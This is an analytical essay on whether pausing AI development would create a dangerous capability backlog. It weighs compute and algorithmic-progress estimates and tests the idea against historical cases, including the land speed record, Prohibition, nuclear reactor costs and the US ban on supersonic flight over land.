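# Did restrained technologies come back safer? Reactors, supersonic aircraft, gene editing and the overhang objection to an AI pause

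## What the overhang objection says and how history could test it

An AI pause stops or caps the training of more capable AI systems for a limited or open-ended period. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, a US think tank. The simplest option in *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, is a temporary stop during which companies would use all their computing power to serve customers and none for training. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would postpone the development of AI that far exceeds human ability until developers can build it safely, potentially for decades. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic, the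 company behind the Claude models, thinks a credible slowdown would need several well-funded laboratories in several countries to stop together and check on one another.

Critics who raise the overhang objection argue that capability builds up during an AI pause and arrives all at once when the pause ends, leaving the world less safe than steady progress would have. History could test this prediction about what happens after people hold back a technology, because governments have restrained other technologies and later allowed them to return.

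A restraint is a ban, a moratorium, a funding halt or a rule that keeps a technology well below what its makers could do and want to do. The return comes when governments lift or loosen the restraint and development or use picks up again. An input is something the technology depends on that can improve separately, as engines did for cars. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts three inputs to AI: compute, algorithms and data. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a system. Algorithmic progress means better methods that let developers reach the same performance with less compute. Effective compute is compute multiplied by that gain, and it matters most for the size of a jump.

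Overhang is the gap between what a technology can do under restraint and what it could quickly do if the restraint were lifted. The word also has an older meaning in AI, the low cost of running a model once it is trained. That use seems less common now, according to a comment on the blog of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI.

### The objection, step by step

Suppose governments stop the largest training runs for three years. Chip designers keep releasing faster chips, because gamers, ordinary businesses and existing AI services still buy them. Researchers keep improving methods on smaller models. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) concluded that a cap on compute alone would probably not slow this work dramatically. When the pause ends, a developer with the same budget can buy more computation, use it more efficiently, and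 train a system several steps beyond the last one anybody has studied. Without the pause, the systems in between would have come out one after another. Safety researchers would have tested each one, and the public would have had time to get used to it. After the pause, they have a few months at most for the same testing and adjustment.

*AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (Belrose, 2023) sets out this argument in full. Researchers working on alignment, or making AI systems do what people intend, watch a system, correct what goes wrong and look again. Belrose argues that a pause breaks this loop because it confines them to models they already understand. At the time that meant GPT-4, which Belrose thought developers could already align pretty well. The larger worry is a "fast takeoff", a sudden and discontinuous rise in capability. Belrose attributes almost all of the catastrophic risk from misaligned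 AI to such scenarios, because they leave little time to notice a fault and intervene.

Much of Belrose's case is about politics. Most pause proposals in 2023 left chip development alone because the same chips have so many other uses. Belrose expected a pause to end quickly or haphazardly, though governments could in principle lift it gradually, which would spread out the jump. Even with a careful phase-out, Belrose added, the hardware available to developers would improve faster than it would have without a pause.

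Belrose also points to the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when alignment researchers had no general-purpose system to experiment on, and judges that their theoretical work achieved very little. This seems weak evidence about a pause, because researchers would keep the models that exist on the day it starts. By 2026 those included systems that contribute more than 80 percent of the code at Anthropic, by the company's own count in Quartz. Safety researchers would have plenty to study, although they would still lack the next system.

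Belrose refers readers to Matthew Barnett on the danger of a pause that never ends, and the overhang adds to that danger. Everyone can foresee the jump, and it grows with every year of waiting, so officials have more reason each year to extend the pause or to relax it so slowly that little changes. Temporary stops do sometimes become permanent. Germany's 2011 nuclear moratorium was meant to last three months and became part of a complete phase-out. However, Barnett's point is in tension with Belrose's, because if fear of the jump keeps the pause in place, the jump does not happen. The downsides of the pause are then the lost benefits of AI and whatever policing is needed to make everyone comply.

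People who favour slowing AI down have since raised the objection too. The AI Futures Project warns that compute left idle under an international agreement could lead to a very fast takeoff once the agreement dissolves. Its own Plan A has the United States and China hold back software while they continue building data centres. *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, from Forethought, a research organisation broadly sympathetic to the plan, calculates how much this could speed up a takeoff. Compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and a hundredfold again by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI at a growing pace, about five times faster. If the agreement broke down in 2033, the explosion would therefore be 25 times faster than one without the plan, and if it broke down in 2040, about 600 times faster.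 Companies would also have a stock of published algorithms that the agreement forbids them to use, and a country that broke the agreement could start using them at once.

These multiples are so large because Plan A, by design, allows one input to keep growing. Forethought leans towards the opposite arrangement, in which governments freeze the construction of chips and data centres and let software advance slowly. That would leave a much smaller overhang. So a good part of the overhang depends on how governments design the pause.

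Stored-up compute can also weaken a pause while it is still in force. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, modelled a pause between two rival countries in which compute keeps growing. In the example, a country that starts cheating when the pause begins needs 12 months to reach the frozen frontier, but if it starts two years later it needs less than six. The other country has less and less time to respond, and at some point the agreement is no longer worth the monitoring it requires.

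### Resuming the old pace, or returning to the old trend

Whether capability jumps after a pause depends on how AI progress works. Zach Stein-Perlman, in AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, described two simplified models. In one, progress resumes at its old rate, so a three-year pause delays every later milestone by three years and capability does not jump. In the other, an underlying curve keeps rising during the pause, and developers return to it as soon as they are allowed to. This return is catch-up growth, which is faster than growth before the restraint and closes the gap to the old trend. Stein-Perlman thinks the truth is somewhere between the two models but does not claim to know where.

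A jump also requires the restraint to end suddenly. An expiry date, a court ruling or a scare about a rival's progress might end it, or developers might find a way around the rules. If the ceiling rises gradually or stays in place permanently, what developers could do without it matters much less.

Full catch-up also looks unlikely because AI progress builds on earlier progress. A team would do better at a training run of 10²⁸ operations if it had completed one a tenth that size a year earlier. AI products bring in revenue and investment, frontier work attracts talented staff, and AI tools speed up research. A pause weakens all of these, so developers return to a lower curve than the one they would have followed without it.

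A formal model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026), by the same economist who studied the agreements, gives a result between those of the two simple models. In it, compute doubles every six months whatever a laboratory does, and research speed rises with the square root of compute. A laboratory that pauses for a year therefore returns with four times the compute and, other things equal, twice the research speed. In Gan's scenario, going from AI that automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything takes 18 months without a pause. After a 12-month pause, the same progress takes about 11 months, so the laboratory finishes roughly five months later than it would have without pausing. The inputs are one forecasting group's judgments and some assumptions, so the result illustrates the mechanism but does not measure it.

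### How large the backlog could be

Take a three-year pause and a developer who returns with the same budget. Belrose assumed that the calculation a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years, as it did between 2006 and 2021. Three years is 1.2 doublings, and 2^1.2 is about 2.3. For methods, a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues has the compute needed for a given result halving about every eight months. Three years contains 4.5 such periods, and 2^4.5 is about 22.6. The gains multiply, because the better methods work on every extra chip:

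2.3 × 22.6 ≈ 52

The developer can train as though it had 52 times its old compute.

The software figure accounts for most of this result and is the less certain of the two. Ho and colleagues used 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports their 95 percent confidence interval for the halving time as 4.5 to 14.3 months. With the other figure unchanged, the total falls from about 590 at the shortest halving time to 13 at the longest.

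Newer estimates are mostly higher. *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from Epoch AI, a group that tracks the field, reports that AI chip performance per dollar has risen 49 percent a year since 2023, or 3.3-fold over three years. For software, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, or 216-fold over three years. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 percent range from 2 to 50. This estimate includes better training data and the further training models get after their initial training, which earlier estimates captured poorly. At tenfold a year, the combined hardware and software gain over three years is 3.3 × 1,000, or about 3,300-fold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the AI safety research institute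 MIRI, gives an even higher estimate.

All of these totals are uncertain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that part of the measured software gain may come from the growth of training runs rather than from new ideas, and a pause would stop that part.

Each further step in capability takes a multiple of the compute before it, so 3,300 times the effective compute does not mean a system 3,300 times as capable. It is more useful to compare the backlog with the progress that the pause displaced. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models grows fivefold a year. Combined with a tenfold annual software gain, effective compute grows fiftyfold a year, or 125,000-fold in three years. At that rate, a backlog of 3,300 equals about two years of ordinary progress. With the older software estimate and a backlog of 52, it equals about a year and a half.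 A developer with its old budget would therefore recover between half and two-thirds of the lost progress at once, if it could use the whole backlog immediately. The rest would take more money and larger data centres. The biggest of these take about two years to build, unless companies have already built them during the pause to serve customers.

### Would the inputs keep improving?

All this arithmetic assumes that a pause would not slow progress in chips and methods, and the main reply to the objection is that it would. Laboratories barred from training larger models would have less reason to order chips. Chipmakers would then invest less in new designs and factories, investors would put their money elsewhere, and fewer people would enter the field. Some of the missed work also has to be done in sequence, so developers could not rush through it after the pause, however much money they had.

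The critics tend to overlook this reply's point about timing. An overhang reduces the time safety researchers have with intermediate systems only if developers use it up faster than they would have made the same progress without a pause. Someone who expects the last stretch before superintelligence to take only a year or two anyway can raise this objection only if they believe developers would use up the overhang in months. A pause also delays dangerous systems directly, while the jump in capabilities afterward is a side effect. That side effect could outweigh the delay, but critics would need to show that it is large enough.

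Defenders of the objection answer that several generations of chips would arrive anyway. Manufacturers commit to designs years ahead and sell to many customers besides frontier laboratories. A ceiling on the largest training runs would also leave most other AI research untouched. One version of this answer assumes three chip generations in three years, each bringing a fourfold gain, for 64 times the computation per dollar. By Epoch AI's figures, the gain over three years was 3.3 times, so that estimate is about twenty times too high. The general point is more plausible than the estimate, because people would keep using existing AI and would need chips to do so.

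The size of the backlog depends heavily on how much AI's inputs would keep improving during a pause, which is a question for evidence about the AI industry. If the reply is half right, and a pause halves the rate at which each input improves, the backlog falls from 52 to about 7, because growth at half the rate yields the square root of the total. The table repeats the calculation for the newer estimates and for both ends of Epoch AI's range.

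| Hardware gain per year | Software gain per year | Backlog after three years | Backlog at half those rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.32× (doubling in 2.5 years) | 2.83× (halving in 8 months) | 52× | 7× |
| 1.49× | 2.83× | 75× | 9× |
| 1.49× | 6× | 710× | 27× |
| 1.49× | 10× | 3,300× | 58× |
| 1.49× | 2× (low end) | 26× | 5× |
| 1.49× | 50× (high end) | 410,000× | 640× |

Some backlog survives in every row. Whether it amounts to a jolt or a catastrophe is more than the arithmetic can decide.

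### Four questions for a technology that comes back

Stein-Perlman doubted that history offers a great parallel, but described what one would look like in AI Impacts' terms. It would be a technology with something like training compute, which increases over time until an outside pause. The pause must come from outside, through law, war or policy, because engineers who stall on a technical obstacle leave no backlog. Some input must also keep improving during the pause, as chips might during an AI pause. Few technologies meet both conditions. Looser parallels are still useful because the objection combines two claims that history can test separately, that growth is unusually fast after a technology returns and that fast growth does more harm.

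Anyone who wants to test it has to ask four things about each case.

1. How fast did the technology grow on its return? The comparison is with its growth before the restraint and with the old trend. Jeffrey Heninger's *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* put this question to a range of technologies.
2. Did it do less harm per unit of use, such as a flight, a patient or a unit of electricity? Total harm misleads here, because a technology that hardly anyone uses will look safe.
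3. Were the rules better? A performance-based rule, for instance, limits the harm itself, such as noise on the ground, and leaves the choice of method to the makers. Rules can improve while the technology stays the same, and the other way round.
4. Did the restraint cause the improvement? Materials, computers and medicine get better over the years anyway, and a technology that returns after decades benefits from them whatever the reason for its absence.

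A technology can come back from restraint both safer and with a backlog of demand, though people often argue as if it must be one or the other. Suppose its use quadruples within a few years of its return while the harm per unit of use falls to a tenth. The critics of restraint would be right about the backlog and its advocates right about safety, and total harm would fall by 60 percent. If use grew twentyfold instead, total harm would double despite the same improvement per unit.

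AI is a harder case because the objection treats speed as a source of harm: the faster systems improve, the less time people have to find their faults. But this link is debatable. In the model of pauses in *Risk Ceilings*, Gan finds that a 12-month pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if safety research achieves nothing, because the laboratory waits while its systems are still fairly harmless and then spends less time at each dangerous level. A pause of the same length that begins after about month 13 raises the risk, because the laboratory waits with a more dangerous system in use. The result for an early pause assumes that a fast advance in capability is no more dangerous than the same advance made slowly. If that assumption is wrong, the catch-up after the pause could add risk, as the critics fear.

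Cause will be the hardest of the four to establish, because governments choose which technologies to allow again. For example, they turned the 1958 moratorium on atmospheric nuclear tests into a treaty in 1963 and have not lifted it since. They may have allowed other technologies to return because those had already become safer for unrelated reasons, in which case it would be wrong to credit restraint for the improvement.

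## A search for overhang in the history of technology

In December 2023 Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, searched the history of technology for cases of overhang. The summary of *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* is "No". His search still seems to be the broadest test of the idea, so its reliability matters.

Heninger drew on two collections with several hundred graphs between them. The Performance Curve Database, which the Santa Fe Institute hosts, has 135 entries, most of which track a technology's average cost and output over time. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) supplied 21 case studies, from bridge spans and cotton gins to chess programs.

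Heninger looked for graphs with a clear upward trend, a pause and then catch-up growth, and checked whether a pause with an outside cause and better inputs explained the shape. Heninger deliberately defined the terms loosely, so that progress could mean cost, output or performance, and inputs could include even a country's general industrial capacity. This made examples easier to find, so it is more significant that Heninger found so few. Heninger also tried to think of technologies that governments had banned and later fully legalised.

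### The land speed record

The nearest match to an overhang was the land speed record. Between the wars, drivers raised it in most years by putting aircraft engines into cars. John Cobb reached 368 mph in August 1939, just before the Second World War shifted industry to weapons production. In 1947 he reached 394 mph, a record that stood for 16 years.

Engineers had meanwhile developed the jet engine for aircraft. In August 1963 Craig Breedlove, a drag racer from Los Angeles, drove a jet car at 407 mph. Three drivers broke the land speed record five times in October 1964, and in November 1965 Breedlove passed 600 mph.

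| Period | Record at start and end (mph) | Average gain per year (mph) |
|---|---|---|
| 1922 to 1939 | 134 to 368 | 14 |
| 1939 to 1947 | 368 to 394 | 3 |
| 1947 to 1963 | 394 to 407 | 1 |
| 1963 to 1965 | 407 to 601 | 85 |
| 1965 to 1983 | 601 to 633 | 2 |
| 1983 to 1997 | 633 to 763 | 9 |

The change looks even sharper in AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records*, which starts the fast period at the second jet car, in 1964. With that start date, the record's growth rate rose from 1.8 to 164 mph a year.

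This was catch-up growth, but it was brief and incomplete. A straight line through the records of 1922 and 1939 would have reached about 725 mph by the end of 1965, well above Breedlove's 601 mph, and about 965 mph by 1983, when the actual record was 633 mph.

Outside events may also have caused only part of the pause. The war took up six of the standstill's about 24 years. After the war, Cobb's piston-engined car gained only 26 mph, so drivers spent most of the standstill waiting for a better engine. Heninger attributes the wait to limited access, since armed forces had first claim on jet engines and private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958, when the Boeing 707 airliner entered service.

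The airliner may have had little to do with it. According to Smithsonian magazine's *The Bonneville Jet Wars*, the record cars used engines designed for American fighters and bombers. Breedlove paid $500 for the type that powered the F-86 Sabre, and his rival Art Arfons paid $600 for the type in the F-104 Starfighter. The sport's rules were another obstacle. Since 1924 they had required the engine to drive the wheels, which a jet does not do, and the governing body for cars refused to recognise Breedlove's 1963 run. It agreed to count jet cars towards the absolute record only in December 1964, after they had broken it repeatedly.

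The land speed record did have a backlog. During the Cold War, air forces funded two decades of work on jet engines, and a few enthusiasts then bought engines for a few hundred dollars each. Ending record-breaking for good would not have affected engine development. Heninger adds that the record had little economic or military value. If it had mattered more, somebody would probably have put a jet engine in a car sooner, and speeds would have risen more smoothly.

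The rush was dangerous. Glenn Leasher died in a jet car at close to 400 mph in 1962, and Breedlove survived a crash at about 500 mph that ended in water. But there were too few drivers to tell whether the sudden growth made record attempts riskier than they had been before the war.

### Pauses with a technical cause

The graph for optical cables looks most like overhang. It plots how much data a cable can carry multiplied by how far. Progress followed a trend, paused, then rapidly returned to the old trend, which continued for more than a decade.

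However, no law or war held the cables back. Engineers improved them in generations, each of which brought quick gains that later levelled off. Most new generations needed one significant design change, but the fourth needed three that worked only together, so it arrived late and brought a bigger improvement. Particle accelerators developed similarly. Collision energies rose slowly as each design neared its limits and quickly once physicists had a new one.

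Heninger is right to exclude both. The same reasoning weakens the land speed record as an example, since piston-engined cars may also have been close to their limit when jets arrived.

### Prohibition and the interwar navies

Prohibition, the US ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933, is closer to what the overhang objection describes. The government banned a technology outright and then lifted the ban nationwide. During the ban, American industry became more productive and foreign producers kept making alcohol, so American brewers and distillers could have come back with much lower costs.

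Heninger could not determine whether alcohol prices fell sharply when Prohibition ended in 1933, because officials reported prices too differently before and after it. Consumption figures that Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel published in 1991 show that Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it. Heninger takes this as a sign that costs did not drop sharply in 1933.

That is weak evidence. Prohibition ended in the middle of the Depression, when people had less money to spend on drink, whatever it cost to make. Alcohol also gets cheaper slowly. Between 2000 and 2023, the price of alcohol for drinking at home rose 44 percent while prices overall rose 79 percent, a fall in real terms of about 20 percent. At that rate, 13 years of stored-up progress would lower the real price by about 12 percent, so even a complete return to trend could not be detected in consumption figures. At most,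 those figures are evidence against a large overhang.

Readers of the study proposed another case, the US navy between the wars. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 largely stopped the great powers from building battleships until the treaty system broke down in 1936. Aircraft, the main input to an aircraft carrier, improved greatly in those years. By one reader's count, the United States entered the Second World War with seven large carriers and built 27 more by 1945.

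Heninger found a data series on naval tonnage that seemed to show overhang for the United States and perhaps Italy, but not for the other great powers. A naval-history blogger then persuaded Heninger that the series was unreliable. It mixed warships with support ships and active ships with reserves, and some values seemed wrong by a factor of ten.

Better data might not settle the matter, because the size of a navy depends mostly on how much a country wants to spend on it. The United States built carriers at that speed because it was at war with Japan, and it would have built many with or without an earlier treaty. Still, the case deserves more attention because it is one of the few in which an international agreement held back a strategically important technology while an input kept improving.

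### Why catch-up growth might be rare

Heninger offers three speculative explanations for the lack of examples. One is that governments seldom lift a ban completely. When a ban is due to expire, the coalition that won it still exists, and the industry that opposes it has become poorer and weaker. Even when a ban ends, some of its restrictions tend to survive in the rules that replace it, as they did after the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA in 1975.

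Heninger supports this with a study by Zach Freitas-Groff of policies that states decided by narrow margins in referendums. About 40 percent were still in force a century later. But the study is also evidence that restraints end fairly often, though perhaps not on schedule, because about 60 percent of the policies had ended within a few decades.

If bans rarely end cleanly, as this explanation holds, there are few clean endings to study, so the lack of catch-up growth is weak evidence about what would happen if an AI pause ended cleanly. The explanation makes overhang less likely overall but leaves open how bad it would be if a pause collapsed overnight.

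The other two explanations are more useful to defenders of a pause, because they predict slow growth even after a full return. New technologies often lose money and depend on promises, which a ban makes less believable. Venture capital leaves quickly and may come back quickly, while skilled people leave more slowly but are hard to win back, and students choose other fields in the meantime. This argument seems most convincing for a young technology without paying customers.

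Heninger's remaining explanation is the fall in demand for inputs, which matters more when the technology makes up a larger share of the market for those inputs. Builders of fast cars bought almost none of the world's jet engines, whereas AI developers buy a large share of advanced chips.

### Reactors a million times cheaper

Heninger's last argument is that people do not expect overhang when they think about other technologies. In the 1960s, American nuclear plants were getting steadily cheaper to build. Then safety rules tightened and costs rose steeply. Advocates of nuclear power say that looser rules could make reactors about ten times cheaper, which would bring costs back to the level of the 1960s. None of them predicts a return to the 1960s trend, which by now would mean reactors about a million times cheaper than today's.

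The figure of a million comes from a line fitted to only four years of data, 1963 to 1966. On that line, costs fall a hundredfold every 23 years, or about 18 percent a year. A reactor that cost a billion dollars in 1966 would have cost about $11,000 in 2023, less than the price of its steel and concrete. Heninger admits that extending the line so far is probably unreasonable.

This shows that nobody should expect a full return to trend after half a century, which few critics of an AI pause would dispute. They worry about a pause of a few years. Extending the same line over only three years would make reactors about 45 percent cheaper, a large but not absurd change.

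Partial overhang is also possible. One reader of the study pointed out that engineers have designed several generations of better reactors that utilities have mostly not built. On that view, looser rules would bring slow growth at first, while the industry rebuilt its workforce and suppliers, and faster growth later. The industry would still be catching up, but there would be years of warning before growth sped up.

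### How much a failed search can show

The main weakness of Heninger's study is that the Performance Curve Database mostly records technologies that people went on making, which are the wrong ones to search for overhang. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013), an earlier analysis of the database, used only technologies with at least ten years of cost and production figures and no missing years. A technology that a government bans outright has missing years almost by definition. Nagy and colleagues also noted that annual production rarely fell by much in their 62 series.

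The 21 case studies have a different bias, because AI Impacts chose them for looking likely to contain sudden jumps. Just over half of the 38 trends it examined did contain a jump worth at least ten years of earlier progress. If jumps often followed outside pauses, some of those pauses should appear in these cases. Heninger found that jumps were more likely to follow a period of accelerating growth. This is probably the study's best evidence against overhang, though government restraint was not AI Impacts' reason for choosing any of the 21.

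Heninger reports that many graphs had pauses followed by similar or slower growth, but not how many of those pauses had outside causes. That number affects how much the scarcity of examples can show. Suppose that half of all pauses with outside causes lead to catch-up growth. A researcher whose graphs included five such pauses would still find one example or none about 19 percent of the time. With twenty, that would happen about once in 50,000 searches. The cases Heninger describes in detail suggest a number closer to five than to twenty.

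So the study gives some reason to doubt that overhang is common, but very little reason to think it cannot happen. A fairer test would start with technologies that governments actually restrained and follow each one until it came back.

Nobody seems to have published such a test since, and later writing on overhang has argued mostly from theory. *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, an essay written in August 2023 and published later, relies on the fall in demand for inputs and doesn't use historical evidence. Anton Leicht, who opposes a pause, has counted a minimal compute overhang among the signs that AI development is going well. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* replies, also without historical evidence, that overhang hardly matters because progress will speed up far more once AI systems do the research without people.

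Research on what makes technologies cheaper offers another way to estimate the backlog. Nagy and colleagues compared several formulas, of which two matter here. In the general form of Moore's law, cost falls exponentially with time *t*. In Wright's law, it falls with cumulative production *x*, because makers learn by doing:

Moore: cost = A·e^(−mt)

Wright: cost = B·x^(−w)

During a complete halt, time passes but cumulative production stops growing. If Moore's law is right and cost falls with time, the technology comes back as cheap as if it had never been halted, which is full overhang. If Wright's law is right and cost falls with cumulative production, the technology comes back at the cost it had when the halt began, and there is no overhang. In normal times the two laws are almost impossible to tell apart, because production tends to grow exponentially. If cumulative production *x* grows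 as e^(gt), Wright's law becomes a version of Moore's with m = wg. Wright's law gave slightly better forecasts for the 62 technologies, but only a large departure from exponential growth in production could clearly separate the two.

During the Second World War, governments ordered weapons because they needed them, whatever the cost, so production no longer rose in step with time. This helps separate the effect of production experience from that of outside technical progress. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2022) found that both reduced costs, in roughly similar proportions.

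If the same split held during a halt, a technology would come back with about half the progress it would normally have made. One whose cost usually falls 10 percent a year would be 41 percent cheaper after five normal years and about 23 percent cheaper after a five-year halt. This is only a rough guide, because Lafond and colleagues studied a surge in production, not a stop. Wright's law also assumes that makers never forget what they have learned. In a long halt, some of that knowledge would be lost as experienced people retired or changed jobs, and the technology could come back more expensive than when it stopped.

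## Supersonic flight over land, banned in 1973

In March 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over the United States. The ban is still in force, but on 30 June 2026 the FAA proposed replacing it with a noise limit. Supersonic flight is therefore only partway through its return, and with no supersonic airliner flying, it is a poor case for measuring growth. It is more useful for studying cause, because the record shows fairly clearly what engineers knew before the ban and what they have learned since.

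### The boom and the ban

An aircraft pushes air aside, and the disturbance travels away as sound. Above Mach 1, the local speed of sound, the aircraft outruns its own pressure waves, which pile up into shock waves at the nose, wings, tail and every other surface that deflects air. FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) explains that these shocks usually merge into two on the way down, one at the front and one at the back. On the ground, the air pressure jumps within a few thousandths of a second, falls below normal and jumps back, which sounds like thunder or a double crack. The boom follows the aircraft for as long as it flies supersonic, not just when it passes Mach 1, so an airliner crossing the continent at 50,000 feet would be heard along a strip about 50 miles wide from coast to coast.

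Engineers measure a boom by its overpressure, the rise above normal air pressure, in pounds per square foot (psf). Concorde, the Anglo-French airliner, produced 1.94 psf on the ground when it flew at Mach 2 and 52,000 feet, according to Huxiu's *FAA拟解禁超音速客机* (2026). Normal air pressure is about 2,100 psf, so the change is tiny, and it does not injure anyone. According to NASA material cited by Huxiu, the public starts to object at 1.5 to 2 psf, and no damage to buildings was found at 1 psf. The harm is mostly annoyance, fright and lost sleep, with an occasional broken window.

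In 1964 the FAA tested how well a city would tolerate sonic booms. From February to July, Air Force jets made about 1,250 booms over Oklahoma City, usually eight a day. Residents filed thousands of damage claims. By the end, about a quarter of those interviewed said they could not live with eight booms a day, a larger share than at the start. The test lasted six months in one city, but a network of supersonic routes would have brought the same noise to most of the country every day, permanently.

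The FAA proposed a ban in April 1970 and adopted it three years later. It said the aim was to protect people from sonic booms, not to forbid speed as such. But researchers could not identify a level of boom that people would accept, and the FAA did not think anyone could monitor and control booms well enough to enforce a limit. It therefore regulated speed, which was easy to check.

Other factors besides the ban held supersonic travel back. Congress stopped funding the American supersonic airliner in 1971. Pan Am and TWA gave up their options on Concorde in January 1973, two months before the ban became final, though they had known for almost three years that it was likely. Fuel prices then rose steeply. Concorde carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, mostly across the Atlantic, where the US ban did not apply. Any airline could have bought supersonic aircraft for ocean routes during those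 years, but only British Airways and Air France did, with 14 aircraft between them. Perhaps more airlines would have bought them if the aircraft could also have flown at supersonic speed from New York to Los Angeles, since manufacturers need a large market to spread the cost of development. But supersonic travel did so badly where it was legal that it probably had problems repeal would not have solved.

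### Two ways to keep the boom off the ground

Designers can reduce the boom by shaping the aircraft so that its shock waves do not merge. Strong shocks travel slightly faster than weak ones and overtake them. If the shocks are similar in strength and spread along a long, slender airframe, they reach the ground separately. The pressure then rises more gradually, and people hear a thump instead of a crack.

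NASA's experimental X-59 applies this idea. The single-seat aircraft is about 100 feet long, and its nose takes up roughly a third of that length. The nose leaves no room for a forward window, so the pilot looks ahead through a camera and a screen. The engine sits on top so that its shock waves go mostly upwards. NASA wants to bring the boom down to 75 perceived decibels, which measure how loud a sound seems to a listener. NASA puts Concorde's boom at about 105.

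The other method, Mach cutoff, depends on the atmosphere and works with an ordinary aircraft. Sound travels faster in warm air than in cold. At cruising altitude, where the temperature is around −57 °C, its speed is about 660 mph, and at the ground on a mild day it is about 761 mph. As a shock wave descends into warmer air, its lower part speeds up and the wave bends back towards the sky. If the aircraft is slow enough, the wave turns round before it reaches the ground. In still air the limit is the ratio of the two speeds:

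761 ÷ 660 ≈ 1.15

An aircraft can fly at up to about Mach 1.15 without its sonic boom reaching the ground, which is known as Mach cutoff. Boom Supersonic, the Colorado company trying to revive supersonic airliners, gives a range that extends to Mach 1.3, but on a mild day that takes a headwind of nearly 100 mph. To keep the boom off the ground, the aircraft's speed over the ground has to stay below the speed of sound at ground level, so the headwind cancels the benefit of the higher Mach number. Ordinary airliners fly at 550 to 600 mph, according to the FAA. An aircraft using Mach cutoff would be about a third faster and save roughly an hour on a 2,500-mile flight. That would be useful to passengers, but it is much slower than Concorde, which flew at 1,350 mph.

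Mach cutoff also has little margin for error. Near the limit, the sound concentrates at the height where the waves turn back upward. A pilot who flies slightly too fast, or through air that differs from the forecast, can bring that concentrated sound down to the ground and cause a louder boom than usual. Even a successful flight creates a faint pressure disturbance below that height, which NASA describes as a low rumble about as loud as background street noise.

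### How old the physics is

If engineers worked out these methods because of the ban, the ban deserves some credit for them. But both are older.

In 1965 Edward McLean, an engineer at NASA's Langley Research Center, showed that the shock waves from a long aircraft at high altitude might not merge fully before reaching the ground. By 1972 Richard Seebass and Albert George of Cornell University had worked out how to distribute an aircraft's volume and lift to minimize the boom. Researchers also understood Mach cutoff by then, in which the atmosphere bends the boom upward before it reaches the ground. In 1970 they flew F-104 fighters past a 1,500-foot instrumented tower in Nevada to measure how the boom behaved near its lower edge.

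Regulators knew about boomless flight too. The FAA wrote in the 1973 rule that supersonic flight without a boom at the surface might become possible, and it created special flight authorisations partly so that future aircraft could demonstrate this. In 1975 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, published guidance on how pilots could fly to keep booms away from people.

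| | Shaping | Mach cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 1965 to 1972 | 1960s |
| First measurements in flight | 2003, modified F-5E fighter | 1970, F-104 fighters |
| Later flights | X-59, from 2025 | F/A-18 fighter in 2012, XB-1 in 2025 |
| Position under the FAA's proposal | Legal only at or below 0.11 psf | The method the FAA expects operators to use first |

Designers in 1973 knew the physics behind a quiet airliner, but they could not calculate the airflow around a complete aircraft in the detail that shaping requires. Engineers did not confirm the theory in flight until August 2003, using a fighter with a rebuilt nose. Mach cutoff requires accurate temperature and wind data along the whole route, a model that predicts where the boom will go, and close control of speed. The FAA was probably right in 1973 that no airline could do this reliably every day.

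Computers and weather forecasting later supplied most of what was missing, and both improved for reasons unrelated to supersonic flight. The ban also allowed much research to continue because it covered only civil aircraft. The armed forces kept flying supersonic, and NASA could keep measuring sonic booms.

Private companies hardly used the exemption that the FAA had written for them. Since 1973, the FAA has granted four special flight authorisations: to Scaled Composites for the spacecraft SpaceShipOne in 2003, Gulfstream in 2010, Boom in 2024 and Hermeus, a maker of fast uncrewed aircraft, in 2026. The paperwork can't have been the main obstacle, because the FAA estimates that an application costs about $111,000, a tiny fraction of the cost of developing an aircraft. But the authorisations covered only research and testing, so a company that proved its aircraft could fly without a boom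 still could not legally have sold tickets for supersonic flights over land.

### What the test aircraft have shown so far

Boom's XB-1, a single-seat demonstrator, made its two supersonic flights in January and February 2025. Boom reported that no audible boom reached the ground, and the FAA accepts this as a demonstration of Mach cutoff. NASA had already recorded Mach cutoff in detail with the F/A-18, so there was little doubt about the physics. The XB-1 flights did not show that an airliner can do the same on scheduled flights between Los Angeles and New York, in whatever weather it meets.

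The X-59 has flown far more often. It first flew on 28 October 2025, for 67 minutes at no more than 230 mph (AIN, *X-59 Heads to Florida as NASA Marks One-year First-flight Anniversary*, 2026). It broke the sound barrier in June 2026, reaching Mach 1.1 (Thompson, *NASA's experimental X-59 jet breaks sound barrier for 1st time*, 2026). On 12 June it reached Mach 1.4 at 55,000 feet, its mission conditions according to Aviation Week (*NASA X-59 Flies At Mach 1.4 ‘Mission Conditions’*, 2026). By the end of October 2026 it had made more than 40 flights and reached Mach 1.53.

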